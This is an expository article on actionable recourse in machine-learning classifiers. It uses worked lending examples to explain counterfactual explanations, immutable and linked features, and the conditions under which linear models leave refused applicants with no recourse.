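# Actionable recourse when some features cannot be changed

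## What recourse is and how it differs from an explanation

In machine learning, recourse is a person's ability to get the decision they want from a predictive model by changing facts about themselves that the model uses. The research literature calls it actionable recourse or algorithmic recourse. Loans are the standard example, but the same question arises when organisations use models to make decisions in hiring, insurance and public services. Someone a bank turns down for having no savings may be able to save, but someone turned down because of age, or an old default that stays on file, cannot change that fact. Other changes may outweigh it, though sometimes no change the person could make is enough.

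### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. A lender's classifier typically separates applicants who are likely to repay from those who are likely to default. Its inputs, called features, are facts such as income or the number of open debts, recorded as numbers (1 or 0 for a yes-or-no fact). Developers fit the model to the records of past borrowers. The fitted model uses a new applicant's features to compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. The lender approves applicants who score at or above a threshold and refuses the rest. "Refusal" here means any model output that the person does not want. The lender chooses the threshold separately from the score, and this choice affects recourse because a person who could reach a low threshold may be unable to reach a higher one.

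Two invented applicants, Ana and Ben, will serve as the running example.

| Feature | Possible values | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income band | 0 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Savings account | no (0), yes (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Open debts | 0 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ever defaulted | no (0), yes (1) | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a lender gives one point per income band and two points for a savings account, subtracts one point per open debt and three for a past default, and approves anyone with a total of 0 or more. Ana and Ben differ only in that Ben once defaulted, and the record of a default never clears. Ana has 2 − 2 = 0 points and gets the loan. Ben has 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 points and does not.

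### Three answers to a refusal

Ben might first receive a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and a person's features and returns one such score per feature. The most widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the real one for inputs similar to the person's, and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. SHAP, introduced in *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them.

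An attribution of this second kind needs a baseline to compare Ben with. He is three points short of Ana, all because of the default. He is nine points short of an applicant with 6 points, who has the top income, a savings account and no debts or defaults. The default accounts for three of those nine points, and income, savings and debts account for two each. Both accounts are correct, but Ben cannot learn from either whether or how he could make up the shortfall. Cheon and colleagues attribute this to the design of the methods, which ignore how people can change their features, and call the result "reasons without recourse". This matters in practice because American lenders commonly use attribution scores to choose the reasons they list in letters to refused borrowers.

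The second thing Ben might receive is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought this idea into the debate over European data protection law. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. As they define it, an explanation lists the actual values of some variables and other values that would have changed the model's score, with all remaining variables held constant. They find one by searching for the point closest to the person's features at which the model gives the desired output.

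For Ben, the explanation could be "You would have been approved had you never defaulted." This is true because, with the same income, savings and debts but no default, his record would be identical to Ana's, and this lender approves Ana. It is also the closest counterfactual if distance means the number of steps by which features change, since no other single step raises his score to 0. But it is useless as advice, because the default happened, the record is accurate, and nothing Ben does from now on will remove it.

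(The statement is true only because this lender approves Ana. Raise the threshold to 1 and the lender refuses her too. Removing Ben's default would then merely put him in her position, and the same sentence would be false.)

Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may rest on data that are correct and that the person cannot change, even where other data could be amended, and they recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals. That would help Ben. The lender would also have approved him if he had a savings account and one open debt instead of two, because 2 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 0, and he can make both of those changes.

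A second lender scores applicants the same way, except that it deducts seven points for a past default. Even with the top income, a savings account and no debts, Ben reaches only 4 + 2 − 7 = −1. Every true counterfactual explanation of this refusal must remove the default, so giving Ben more of them would not help him. "You would have been approved had you never defaulted" is true at both lenders, so Ben cannot tell from that sentence alone whether any change he can still make would get him approved.

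A counterfactual may still be useful even if nobody can act on it. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision and give them grounds to contest it, as well as show them how to get a different result in future. In one of their experiments, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The counterfactuals that brought Black students to the average predicted grade changed their race to white. No student could act on that, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Similarly, if the default on Ben's file belonged to another man of the same name, the sentence about it would point him to the error. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which is about changing a future one. They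 doubt that counterfactual explanations are well suited to contesting decisions, since such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing features they can change. Because recourse is an ability rather than a message, Ben has it at the first lender even if nobody tells him so, and he has none at the second however well the lender explains its decision. Publishing the second lender's model would not help him either. Ustun and colleagues stress that even simple, fully transparent models can leave people without recourse.

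Usage in the field is looser than this. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes recourse as providing counterfactual explanations, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of a neighbouring field, notes that specialists use the two terms interchangeably. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) say that recourse must answer two questions for a refused applicant: why they were refused, and what they should do to get the loan in future. They reviewed more than fifty technical papers and found that the vast majority dealt only with the first question, which may be how the two terms came to be confused. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, also distinguish the two. They say a recourse method should recommend changes that a person can realistically carry out, while counterfactual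 explanations that ignore cause and effect are mainly useful for auditing a model. One reason to prefer the stricter usage is that, under the looser one, the second lender would have given Ben recourse just by sending him the sentence about his default.

### The recourse problem

Whether a person has recourse, and how hard it would be to use, is a problem that can be written down exactly. Ustun and colleagues state it as follows:

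**minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)**

The list *x* holds the person's current feature values. In the order of the table above, Ben's is (2, 0, 2, 1). An action *a* is a list of changes, one per feature, with 0 for a feature that stays unchanged. Opening a savings account and paying off one debt is the action (0, +1, −1, 0), and adding it to *x* gives Ben's new features, (2, 1, 1, 1). The function *f* is the classifier together with its threshold. It outputs +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, so the first condition requires the action to change the refusal to an approval.

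The action set *A*(*x*) contains every change available to a person who starts from *x*. It excludes changes that lead to impossible values, such as half a credit card, and the change is always zero for any feature the person cannot change. The last entry of every action in Ben's set is therefore 0. His reachable set contains all the points he can reach through these actions. If he can move to any income band and any number of debts in the table, and can open a savings account or not, that set has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 members, all of which include the default.

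The cost function measures how difficult an action is for someone at *x*. The analyst can choose any function that assigns zero to doing nothing and never assigns a larger change a lower cost than a smaller one. If each step counts as 1, Ben has two lowest-cost actions at the first lender, each with a cost of 2. He can open a savings account and either repay one debt or move up one income band. If the function instead rated a rise in income as harder than repaying a debt, the action that includes repaying the debt would have the lowest cost. The cost of recourse is the lowest cost of any permitted change that reverses the refusal.

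At the second lender the problem has no solution, because all 50 points in Ben's reachable set lead to refusal. Cheon and colleagues call this a fixed prediction. Ustun and colleagues consider this outcome as informative as a solution, because it certifies that the model gives no recourse to anyone with Ben's features. Methods for generating explanations can miss an action that exists, so their failure to find one is no evidence of a fixed prediction. A certificate requires a method that covers the whole action set, either by checking every point, as with Ben, or by using a mathematical shortcut such as integer programming.

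The certificate is only as reliable as the action set behind it. An analyst who wrongly assumes that Ben's income cannot rise may report that he has no recourse when he does. Ustun and colleagues therefore advise setting loose limits on what people can change. This makes a finding of no recourse hard to dispute, but a finding of recourse less informative, since it might include someone who would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. The cost assigned to each action is meant to expose such cases. Both findings apply only to the current model, so someone has to solve the problem again if the lender retrains it or moves the threshold.

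The formula makes two further assumptions. Writing the new features as *x* + *a* suggests that people can set each feature separately, though one change often brings another. Budde and colleagues give the example of advice to increase both salary and savings, which ignores that savings depend on salary. Cheon and colleagues instead write the new features as *x* + *v* + *z*(*v*), where *v* is the change the person makes and *z*(*v*) is the resulting change in the other features. The formula also takes for granted that approval is what Ben should want. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that recourse usually starts after the target (credit, admission, a job) has been settled.

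### Origins

The mathematics of recourse predates the concern for people who are refused. It began as "inverse classification", which starts from the desired class and finds features that would lead a classifier to assign it. A University of Lisbon online bibliography, MC-SC2's *Publications about: inverse classification*, lists a 2000 paper by Mannino and Koushik on doing this at the lowest cost. Pendharkar (2002) described the task as finding how to change a case's attributes so that it falls into a more desirable class. The person who wanted the change was often not the person in the data. For example, Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2009), in *A Framework for Inverse Classification*, had in mind a company choosing which mailings to send to which customers so that as many as possible would respond.

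Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016) came much closer to the present subject in *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*. They open with a person who was turned down for a loan and wonders what to change before applying again, and they complain that earlier methods without constraints could produce advice like "reduce your age by 30 years". Their method separates out unchangeable features and looks for the best result achievable with a limited amount of effort. For one patient in their heart-disease data, it found changes that cut the predicted risk from 32% to 3%. In *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) searched for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction of a model made of many decision trees. They also distinguished adjustable features from static ones such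 as age, though they tested the method on online adverts, recommending changes that would turn a low-quality advert into a high-quality one.

The term "recourse" entered the literature with a 2018 workshop paper, Spangher and Ustun's *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, which presented the work as a new application of inverse classification. A 2019 paper, written with Liu under the same title, extended it. Earlier work had looked for a good change to one case at a time. Spangher and Ustun proposed checking everyone a model refuses to find out who has any permitted way to gain approval, and how difficult it would be. When they checked models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card holders, some of the models left people with no recourse. Ustun and colleagues traced this to a single feature, which indicated whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested that a developer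 could replace it with one that covers only recent defaults.

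## What makes a feature unchangeable

Anyone who builds an action set has to decide what people can change about each feature. Ben's default was an easy case, but other features are harder. Age changes without anyone choosing it, and a credit score goes up only after something else changes. People can change their marital status, but a bank should not advise them to marry.

### Four kinds of feature

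Ustun and colleagues start from the set of changes a person can make to a single feature. A feature is immutable if the only change in that set is zero for every starting value, as with place of birth. It is conditionally immutable if zero is the only possible change from some starting values but not from others. For example, someone without a doctorate can earn one, but someone with a doctorate cannot go back to never having earned it.

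By that definition, even "ever defaulted" is only conditionally immutable. Ana could still default, changing her 0 to a 1, but Ben can never change his 1 back to a 0. Ustun and colleagues simply call the feature immutable, which doesn't affect anyone's recourse because the only possible change would lower a person's score.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish features that cannot change from features that nobody can act on directly. The two categories would be the same if no feature affected any other, but when features depend on each other, one can change because another did. Nobody can simply choose a higher credit score, for example, but the score may rise after an increase in salary or savings. The paper calls such a feature mutable but non-actionable, and contrasts it with race, which is immutable, and a bank balance, which is actionable.

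The table shows each kind as a constraint on a single feature *j*. As before, *x* stands for current values and *v* for the changes a person makes themselves. The symbol *a* now stands for the total change, including any that follows from changes to other features.

| Kind of feature | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Place of birth | *a*ⱼ = 0 |
| Conditionally immutable | Holds a doctorate (0 or 1) | *a*ⱼ ≥ 0, and *x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ is 0 or 1 |
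| Mutable but non-actionable | Credit score | *v*ⱼ = 0, but *a*ⱼ need not be 0 |
| Actionable | Income band (0 to 4) | *v*ⱼ can be any whole number that keeps *x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ between 0 and 4 |

Papers differ in how they classify limits on changing a feature. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) uses "conditional immutable" for any feature that can move in only one direction, such as level of education. The software described in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) lets the user set each feature to move in both directions, only up, only down, or not at all. By default, every feature can move both ways, so the recommendations could include lowering a customer's age unless the user restricts that feature.

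Even when a feature is actionable, how a person can change it may depend on their other features, and a limit on that feature alone cannot express this dependence. In examples from Karimi and colleagues, someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit, and a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control.

### Constraints that link features

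*Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) calls a constraint separable if it applies to each feature on its own, and shows how much a list of separable constraints leaves out.

Some links come from the way developers turn facts into numbers. They might record marital status (single, married or other) as two yes-or-no features, "single" and "married", with a 0 in both standing for "other". Each feature can be 0 or 1, but they cannot both be 1. If each word stands for the feature's value after the action, the constraint is:

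**single + married ≤ 1**

A single person who marries therefore has to change both entries at once. Income can raise the same problem if a developer splits it into "at least $3,000 a month", "at least $5,000" and "at least $10,000". Separate limits on each feature would allow a person to earn at least $10,000 but less than $3,000.

Other links are logical. People without a job work no hours for pay, and a week has 168 hours, so an analyst can write:

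**weekly hours ≤ 168 × employed**

If "employed" is 0, the hours must be 0 too. If it is 1, they can be anything up to 168.

The passage of time creates a third kind of link. Nobody can have an account for two more years without also getting two years older:

**increase in account history ≤ increase in age**

Suppose a lender gives one point for each year of account history, up to five, subtracts four points from anyone aged 60 or over, and approves applicants with at least five points. Clara is 58 and has had her account for three years, so she has three points. An analyst who holds age constant but lets account history grow will tell her to wait two years. But she will have only four points after one year, and after two she will be 60 and have 5 − 4 = 1 point. She will never have more than that afterwards, because account history earns at most five points. Clara therefore has a fixed prediction,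 and waiting will not get her the loan.

Kothari and colleagues tested how much links between features matter, using records of applicants for home-equity credit. When they applied all the limits on individual features but left out the links, the method of Ustun and colleagues produced an action for 85.9% of the people one model rejected. Only 77.8% had any recourse once the links were included.

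Some limits apply to combinations of actions. A person may be able to work longer hours or study for a degree, but not both. Ustun and colleagues can handle this with a rule that allows a change to at most one feature in a chosen group. For more complicated limits, Kothari and colleagues list every valid combination of values and record which combinations a person can reach from each one. For marital status, such a list would show that a person who leaves "never married" cannot return to it.

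Writing these rules by hand is slow. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses denial constraints, a tool from database management, which can be extracted from data. A denial constraint names a combination that must not occur, such as a person under 17 with a doctorate. In the paper's tests on four datasets, more than half of the counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used generator, broke such rules. But the rules test only whether a record is realistic, not whether a given person can reach it. For example, a record of a 40-year-old without a doctorate is realistic, but someone who already has a doctorate cannot reach it. Karimi and colleagues likewise distinguish plausible results from feasible actions.

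Newer methods do not necessarily account for links between features. *ElliCE* (2026) describes two main classes of constraint, both applied to each feature separately. The first freezes features such as demographic facts and historical records, and the second keeps other features within a range.

### Immutable and protected

Protected attributes are those on which the law prohibits discrimination. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers religion, marital status and age, among others, and Britain's Equality Act also lists disability. Race is both protected and immutable, but most other protected attributes are not immutable.

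Age is a protected attribute that changes every year whatever a person does, so it is best described as mutable but non-actionable. Kothari and colleagues do not let a person choose a different age, but they let age rise when a linked feature, such as years at an address, rises. Karimi and colleagues instead classify age as actionable, but only upward. In their example, a model rated a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938, and their method recommended that he wait a year and borrow $800 less. Neither approach lets age fall, but only Karimi and colleagues count waiting as an action.

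Marital status is protected too, but people marry and divorce, so a constraint of *a*ⱼ = 0 does not accurately describe what can happen. Ustun and colleagues list "married" separately from immutable features, as something that "should not be considered actionable", which is a judgement about what a lender may ask of people. Religion is similar, because people can convert, but no lender should make a loan depend on their doing so. Disability is harder to write as a single rule because some conditions are permanent and others pass or respond to treatment. The true constraint therefore differs from person to person, though the objection to asking for a change is the same for everyone.

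Ben cannot change his default, and discrimination law does not treat it as a protected attribute. Removing every protected attribute from a model may therefore still leave him without recourse.

Fairness can also be a reason to freeze a feature that is neither protected nor immutable. In one experiment, *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) freezes a loan's interest rate on the ground that asking an applicant to change it would be unfair.

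Kothari and colleagues list "preventing changes to protected attributes" alongside physical limits. Both are encoded as *a*ⱼ = 0, but the results mean different things. If a model rejects Ben at every point he can reach with his default frozen, he cannot get the loan. An unmarried woman rejected at every point she can reach with her marital status frozen might still get the loan by marrying, but a lender could not decently recommend that, and the model may also be discriminating against unmarried people. To find which features are responsible, Ustun and colleagues suggest running an audit twice, once with a feature frozen and once with it free to change. If she can be approved only when marital status is free to change, the rejection depends on it.

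### Who decides what can change

In published research, the experimenters usually decide which features are unchangeable, and they disagree even about the same data. The Adult dataset, drawn from American census records, is commonly used to test recourse methods. *CARLA* (2021), a software library for comparing these methods, freezes age, sex and race. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* freezes only race and gender. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) freezes race, sex and native country, which leaves age and marital status open to change. For a 24-year-old man in the data, its method selected an explanation that changed neither his age nor his marital status but raised his capital gains from 0 to 17,327. This explanation respects every frozen feature, but few people could act on it.

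Researchers also disagree about features that matter a great deal to lenders. They have treated the same facts in three different ways in two standard sets of borrowers' records, Give Me Some Credit and German Credit.

| Feature | Open to change | Frozen | Changes only through other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past late payments (Give Me Some Credit) | Ustun and colleagues | Kothari and colleagues | Budde and colleagues |
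| Length of the loan (German Credit) | Ustun and colleagues | Kothari and colleagues | Karimi and colleagues |

Each of these choices is plausible. An applicant can ask for a shorter loan, but someone who needs this particular loan may not be able to, and the amount may determine the length. Still, the same model could appear to offer the same borrowers recourse in one of these studies and not in another.

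To reduce this discretion, Kothari and colleagues separate constraints that hold for everyone, which they call inherent, from those specific to one person. An analyst can often find inherent constraints in a data dictionary, the document that defines each feature, such as that a count must be a whole number or that two features encode the same fact. This works only if the dictionary is informative. One benchmark in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) is a set of Australian credit applications whose fourteen features are named A1 to A14, so nobody can tell from the names what an applicant could change.

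People may disagree about what belongs on the list. Kothari and colleagues recommend stating each constraint in plain language, so that people without technical training can dispute it, then repeating the audit with only the constraints that everyone accepts. If the model still rejects someone at every reachable point, the dispute does not affect that person's case.

### One person's limits

An applicant who is caring for a parent may have no time for extra work, a limit that a data dictionary cannot show. Budde and colleagues divide such limits into two types. A hard constraint removes a feature from one person's action set. A soft constraint leaves the feature available but gives it a larger weight in that person's cost function, so a method recommends changing it only if the alternatives are worse. They propose asking people about these limits before generating any advice. People could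 sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or score each one.

Budde and colleagues had no real answers from people about which features they could change, so they simulated them. Their main test used artificial loan applicants, generated from equations modelled on the German Credit dataset. In principle, everyone could act on four features: income, savings, loan length and loan amount. The researchers then limited each person to three, two or one of these, chosen at random. They compared two methods. The first was a grid search that used the true equations and accepted a result only if it was plausible, meaning that the person's new profile was at least as likely in the data as their old one. The second, iCARMA, was a trained neural network that favoured plausible results but did not require them.

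| Features each person could change | Grid search: approval reached | iCARMA: approval reached | iCARMA: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Most of the fall in the grid search's results comes from the plausibility requirement. When Budde and colleagues dropped that requirement, the search found changes that led to approval for 99.4% of people with two available features and 87.6% of people with one, but only a quarter of the resulting profiles were plausible. In this experiment, hard constraints seldom made approval impossible. More often they left people with changes that produced unusual profiles, and it is unclear how many real applicants could make those changes.

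In a smaller test on real borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, random hard constraints reduced iCARMA's success rate from 88% to 75.3%.

The effect on cost was smaller. As the number of available features fell from four to one, the average cost of the grid search's recommendations, measured as a distance between feature values, rose from 0.057 to 0.077. But Budde and colleagues averaged only over recommendations that worked, which excludes people for whom the search found nothing, so the average could rise only slightly even if many people lost recourse.

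With soft constraints, where simulated people ranked all four features without ruling any out, the grid search succeeded as often as before. The share of people it advised to change their least preferred feature fell from 61.4% to between 38.7% and 49.2%, depending on how steeply the weights rose. Someone who can only say "this would be hard" when they mean "this is impossible" may therefore still receive useless advice. Asking about hard limits may also be easier on people. Budde and colleagues report that Koh, Kim and Jo found in 2024 that letting people rule out changes reduced their frustration, while asking them to set priorities increased their mental effort.

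In their last experiment, Budde and colleagues tested for differences between groups. They assigned each artificial applicant a race at random, so race was unrelated to income, savings or the decision. They then let each applicant change only two features, which depended on one of two profiles. Applicants with the "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while those with the other profile were more likely to be able to change the amount and length of the loan. When 90% of white applicants but only 5% of non-white applicants had the privileged profile, racial gaps appeared in the cost and plausibility of recourse. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features missed these gaps. Women already faced higher costs than men without individual limits, and the gap widened even when the profiles were assigned at random. When the profiles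 depended on race, non-white women fared worst.

Budde and colleagues built the racial difference into their simulation, which they describe as stylised, so the result cannot show how large such gaps are among real borrowers. It does show that an audit can miss a gap completely if it uses the same action set for everyone.

### Errors in both directions

A loose action set contains everything a person can do and some things they cannot, so it can lead to advice that is impossible to follow. A tight action set leaves out some of what they can do, so it can lead to the false conclusion that they have no recourse.

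Ustun and colleagues advise setting loose limits on how features can change, because a finding that someone has no recourse is then hard to dispute. A finding that someone does have recourse is hard to dispute when the limits are tight enough that the person can make every change they allow. An audit based only on inherent constraints uses limits that are loose for anyone with further constraints of their own. Kothari and colleagues therefore say that such an audit can show that a model leaves people without recourse but cannot certify that the model is safe.

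The first lender deducts three points for Ben's default. Suppose it knows for certain only that he can repay his debts. Repaying both would give him 2 − 3 = −1 point, which is not enough for approval. But the loose set of 50 points includes several approvals, such as the one he would get by opening a savings account and repaying one debt. The lender therefore has to ask whether he can open the account or earn more before it can promise him recourse or rule it out. The second lender, which deducts seven points, does not need to ask, because even the loose set contains no approval.

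The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A person can see at once that advice to grow younger is wrong. The advice Clara received looks reasonable, and she would discover the mistake only after waiting two years. Someone who is told that nothing can be done may never discover the mistake, because they have no reason to try.

Treating age as fixed can produce a set that both includes points a person can't reach and omits points they can. Clara's set included a point she can never reach, where she is still 58 but has five years of account history, and omitted the points she will reach as she gets older. If a lender refuses everyone under 25, treating age as fixed would lead to the conclusion that a 24-year-old applicant has no recourse, when the applicant only has to wait until they turn 25.

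## Recourse in linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Points-based scorecards work this way. So does logistic regression, a statistical method that converts the total into a probability without changing how it ranks applicants. Because the score is a sum, anyone who knows the weights can separate the part a refused person can change from the part they cannot. They can then often work out with simple arithmetic whether that person has recourse.

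### The highest reachable score

Suppose a model uses *n* features and a lender approves scores of 0 or above. The score is:

**s(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ**

Here w₀ is a starting score that everyone receives. A lender with a different threshold can subtract it from w₀, so that the comparison is always with 0. If a person takes action *a*, the new score has two parts:

**s(x + a) = [w₀ + sum of wⱼxⱼ over features they cannot change] + [sum of wⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) over features they can]**

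The first bracket is the fixed part of the score, which is the same at every point in the person's reachable set, and the second is the changeable part. The person has recourse exactly when the highest score they can reach is at least 0, because the action that leads to that score then reverses the refusal. If the highest score is below 0, no permitted action reverses the refusal.

The highest score is easy to find when each changeable feature has a lowest reachable value lⱼ and a highest reachable value uⱼ, and changing one feature does not restrict the others. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. Features with positive weights should therefore go to their upper end, and features with negative weights to their lower end:

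**highest reachable score = fixed part + sum of wⱼuⱼ where wⱼ > 0 + sum of wⱼlⱼ where wⱼ < 0**

If constraints link the features, as they did for Clara's age and account history, this formula gives only an upper limit, because a person may be unable to reach the best value of every feature at once.

### Ana and Ben at a stricter lender

A third lender uses the same points as the first one but starts everybody at −5:

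**score = −5 + income band + 2 · savings − debts − 3 · ever defaulted**

The classifier approves scores of 0 or above. Ana and Ben both have an income in band 2, no savings account and two debts, so it now refuses both.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part | −5 | −5 − 3 = −8 |
| Changeable part today | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |
| Score today | −5 | −8 |
| Best changeable part | 4 + 2 − 0 = 6 | 4 + 2 − 0 = 6 |
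| Highest reachable score | 1 | −2 |

Ana has recourse because she can reach a score one point above the lender's threshold. Ben has none, because he would fall short even if he had the top income, a savings account and no debts. If the lender lowered the threshold to −2, Ben would have recourse, and if it raised the threshold to 2, Ana would lose hers.

Ana's margin of one point also determines which features she must change. Without a savings account, the best score she can reach is −5 + 4 = −1, so she must open one. The largest possible improvements to her income and her debts are worth two points each, and she can give up only one point, so she must also move up at least one income band and repay at least one debt. In general, a person must change any feature whose best improvement is worth more than their margin.

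Ben's result holds for anyone who has ever defaulted, because they all have a fixed part of −8 at this lender and can add at most 6. A single calculation therefore covers all 50 profiles that include a default. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds such groups for linear classifiers under more complicated constraints. It searches for the largest "box", meaning a range of values for each feature, in which everyone has a fixed prediction. The method needs the model and a description of the possible applicants but no records of real ones, so an auditor could use it before a lender has refused anybody.

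### Replacing "ever" with "recently"

Changing one word in the definition of a feature could let Ben get the loan. If the lender asked whether he had defaulted recently, his answer would eventually change from 1 to 0. His highest reachable score would then rise from −2 to 1, and he could get the loan by doing what Ana has to do.

Ustun and colleagues suggested this replacement after their audit of credit card data. It would not help Ben immediately, because he can change "recently defaulted" only by waiting, and his prediction is fixed until then. The lender would also have to refit the model, which could change all the weights, and repeat the audit. It would lose any information that an old default provides about the risk of a new one.

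American law limits how long adverse information can stay on a credit report. According to *How long can negative information stay on my credit report?*, a consumer page from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, items such as collection actions and charge-offs (debts that a lender has written off) may remain for seven years. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts criminal convictions. A model whose only data on defaults comes from these reports therefore has a "recently defaulted" feature, even if its developers call it something else.

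### The shortest change when features have no limits

If features can take any real value, a person who can change at least one feature with nonzero weight can always reach the threshold, so the question is how far they have to go. Let w·x be the whole score, including w₀. A refused person has a negative score and needs to gain |w·x| points. Let w_A contain the weights on the features they can change, and let ‖ ‖ denote ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares.

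An action *a* reverses the refusal if w_A·a is at least |w·x|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w_A·a can never exceed ‖w_A‖ times ‖a‖. The action must therefore have a length of at least:

**|w·x| / ‖w_A‖**

An action of this length is enough if it changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so this is the shortest possible change. When the person can change every feature, w_A contains all the weights except w₀, and the distance becomes |w·x| / ‖w‖. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses this formula to measure the smallest change to an input that alters a linear classifier's prediction.

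Freezing a feature removes its weight from the denominator but leaves its contribution to the score in the numerator. Ben's numerator is 8. If he could change everything, including the default, the shortest change would be 8/√15, about 2.07. With the default frozen, it is 8/√6, about 3.27, which is 58% longer. The percentage increase is the same for everyone this lender refuses, because the ratio ‖w‖/‖w_A‖ does not depend on the person.

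Ustun and colleagues give a different expression in an appendix, |w_A·x_A| / ‖w_A‖², which squares the denominator and leaves the starting score and the frozen features out of the numerator. It cannot be right, because Ben's changeable features add up to 0 points, so the formula would make his shortest change zero even though he is eight points short. Their upper bound on the average cost of recourse relies on this expression and needs the same correction, but their integer program, described below, does not use it.

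The distance formula also shows why limits matter. Ben's shortest change would be to go up 1.33 income bands, repay 1.33 debts and open 2.67 savings accounts. Nobody can do that, and under the real limits he has no recourse.

### When a model gives everyone recourse

Ustun and colleagues state three general results about linear classifiers.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| The model uses only actionable features, and it approves some people and refuses others | Everyone has recourse |
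| No feature has limits, and at least one is actionable | Everyone has recourse |
| Every feature has limits, and at least one is immutable | Some people may have no recourse |

The two results about limits also assume that the weights are not zero and that the model approves some people and refuses others.

If people can change every feature, a refused person can copy the profile of someone the model approves. This proof works for any classifier, but it requires that people can reach every value from any starting point. It therefore doesn't cover conditionally immutable features, such as holding a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose. Ustun and colleagues suggest that organisations assessing a model's effects screen it by asking whether people can alter all of its features, regardless of their current values.

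If feature values have no limits, one actionable feature is enough to guarantee recourse, because a person can change it far enough to offset all the others. For example, a high enough income would outweigh any number of defaults. This guarantee has little practical value because nobody's income can rise without limit.

When features have limits, an immutable feature may subtract more points than people can gain by changing other features. Ustun and colleagues prove this with a model that has *d* yes-or-no features worth one point each, an immutable feature that subtracts more than one point, and a threshold of *d*. Anyone with the immutable feature falls short even if they have all the others. This proves only that some people may lack recourse. Ana's lender also uses an immutable feature, and whether it leaves a particular person without recourse depends on the highest score they can reach.

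More accurate predictions will not necessarily give everyone recourse. In another example from the paper, every feature makes repayment more likely, but only people who have all of them are more likely than not to repay. The most accurate possible classifier refuses everyone else, so anyone who lacks an immutable feature can never be approved.

*Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, published in 2026, extends the two results about limits to models that learn in context. Such a model receives a new applicant's record along with labelled examples, such as past applicants and whether they repaid, and makes a prediction without further training. Different examples can lead to a different decision about the same person. The proofs cover a simple model with a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism used in language models. Once the examples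 are chosen, this model's score is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, so the arguments for ordinary linear classifiers still apply. As the number of examples grows, both in training and in use, the easiest recourse under this model approaches the easiest recourse under the underlying linear model.

The systems people use for this kind of prediction are not linear, so the proofs do not apply to them, and the paper tested several by experiment instead. With 32 examples from the Australian credit applications, its trial-and-error search found a change that worked for everyone refused by TabPFN-2.5, a model built for tables of data, and for 79% to 100% of those refused by five language models. Success generally became more consistent with more examples.

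### Finding the cheapest action

The highest reachable score shows whether a person has recourse but not which action is easiest. For Ana, let *i* be the number of income bands she goes up, *s* be 1 if she opens a savings account and 0 otherwise, and *r* be the number of debts she repays. If every step costs 1, her problem is:

**minimise i + s + r subject to i + 2s + r ≥ 5, with i and r equal to 0, 1 or 2, and s equal to 0 or 1**

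There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and only three of them earn five points. The lowest cost among those three is 4. At that cost, Ana can open the account and either go up one band and repay both debts, or go up two bands and repay one debt.

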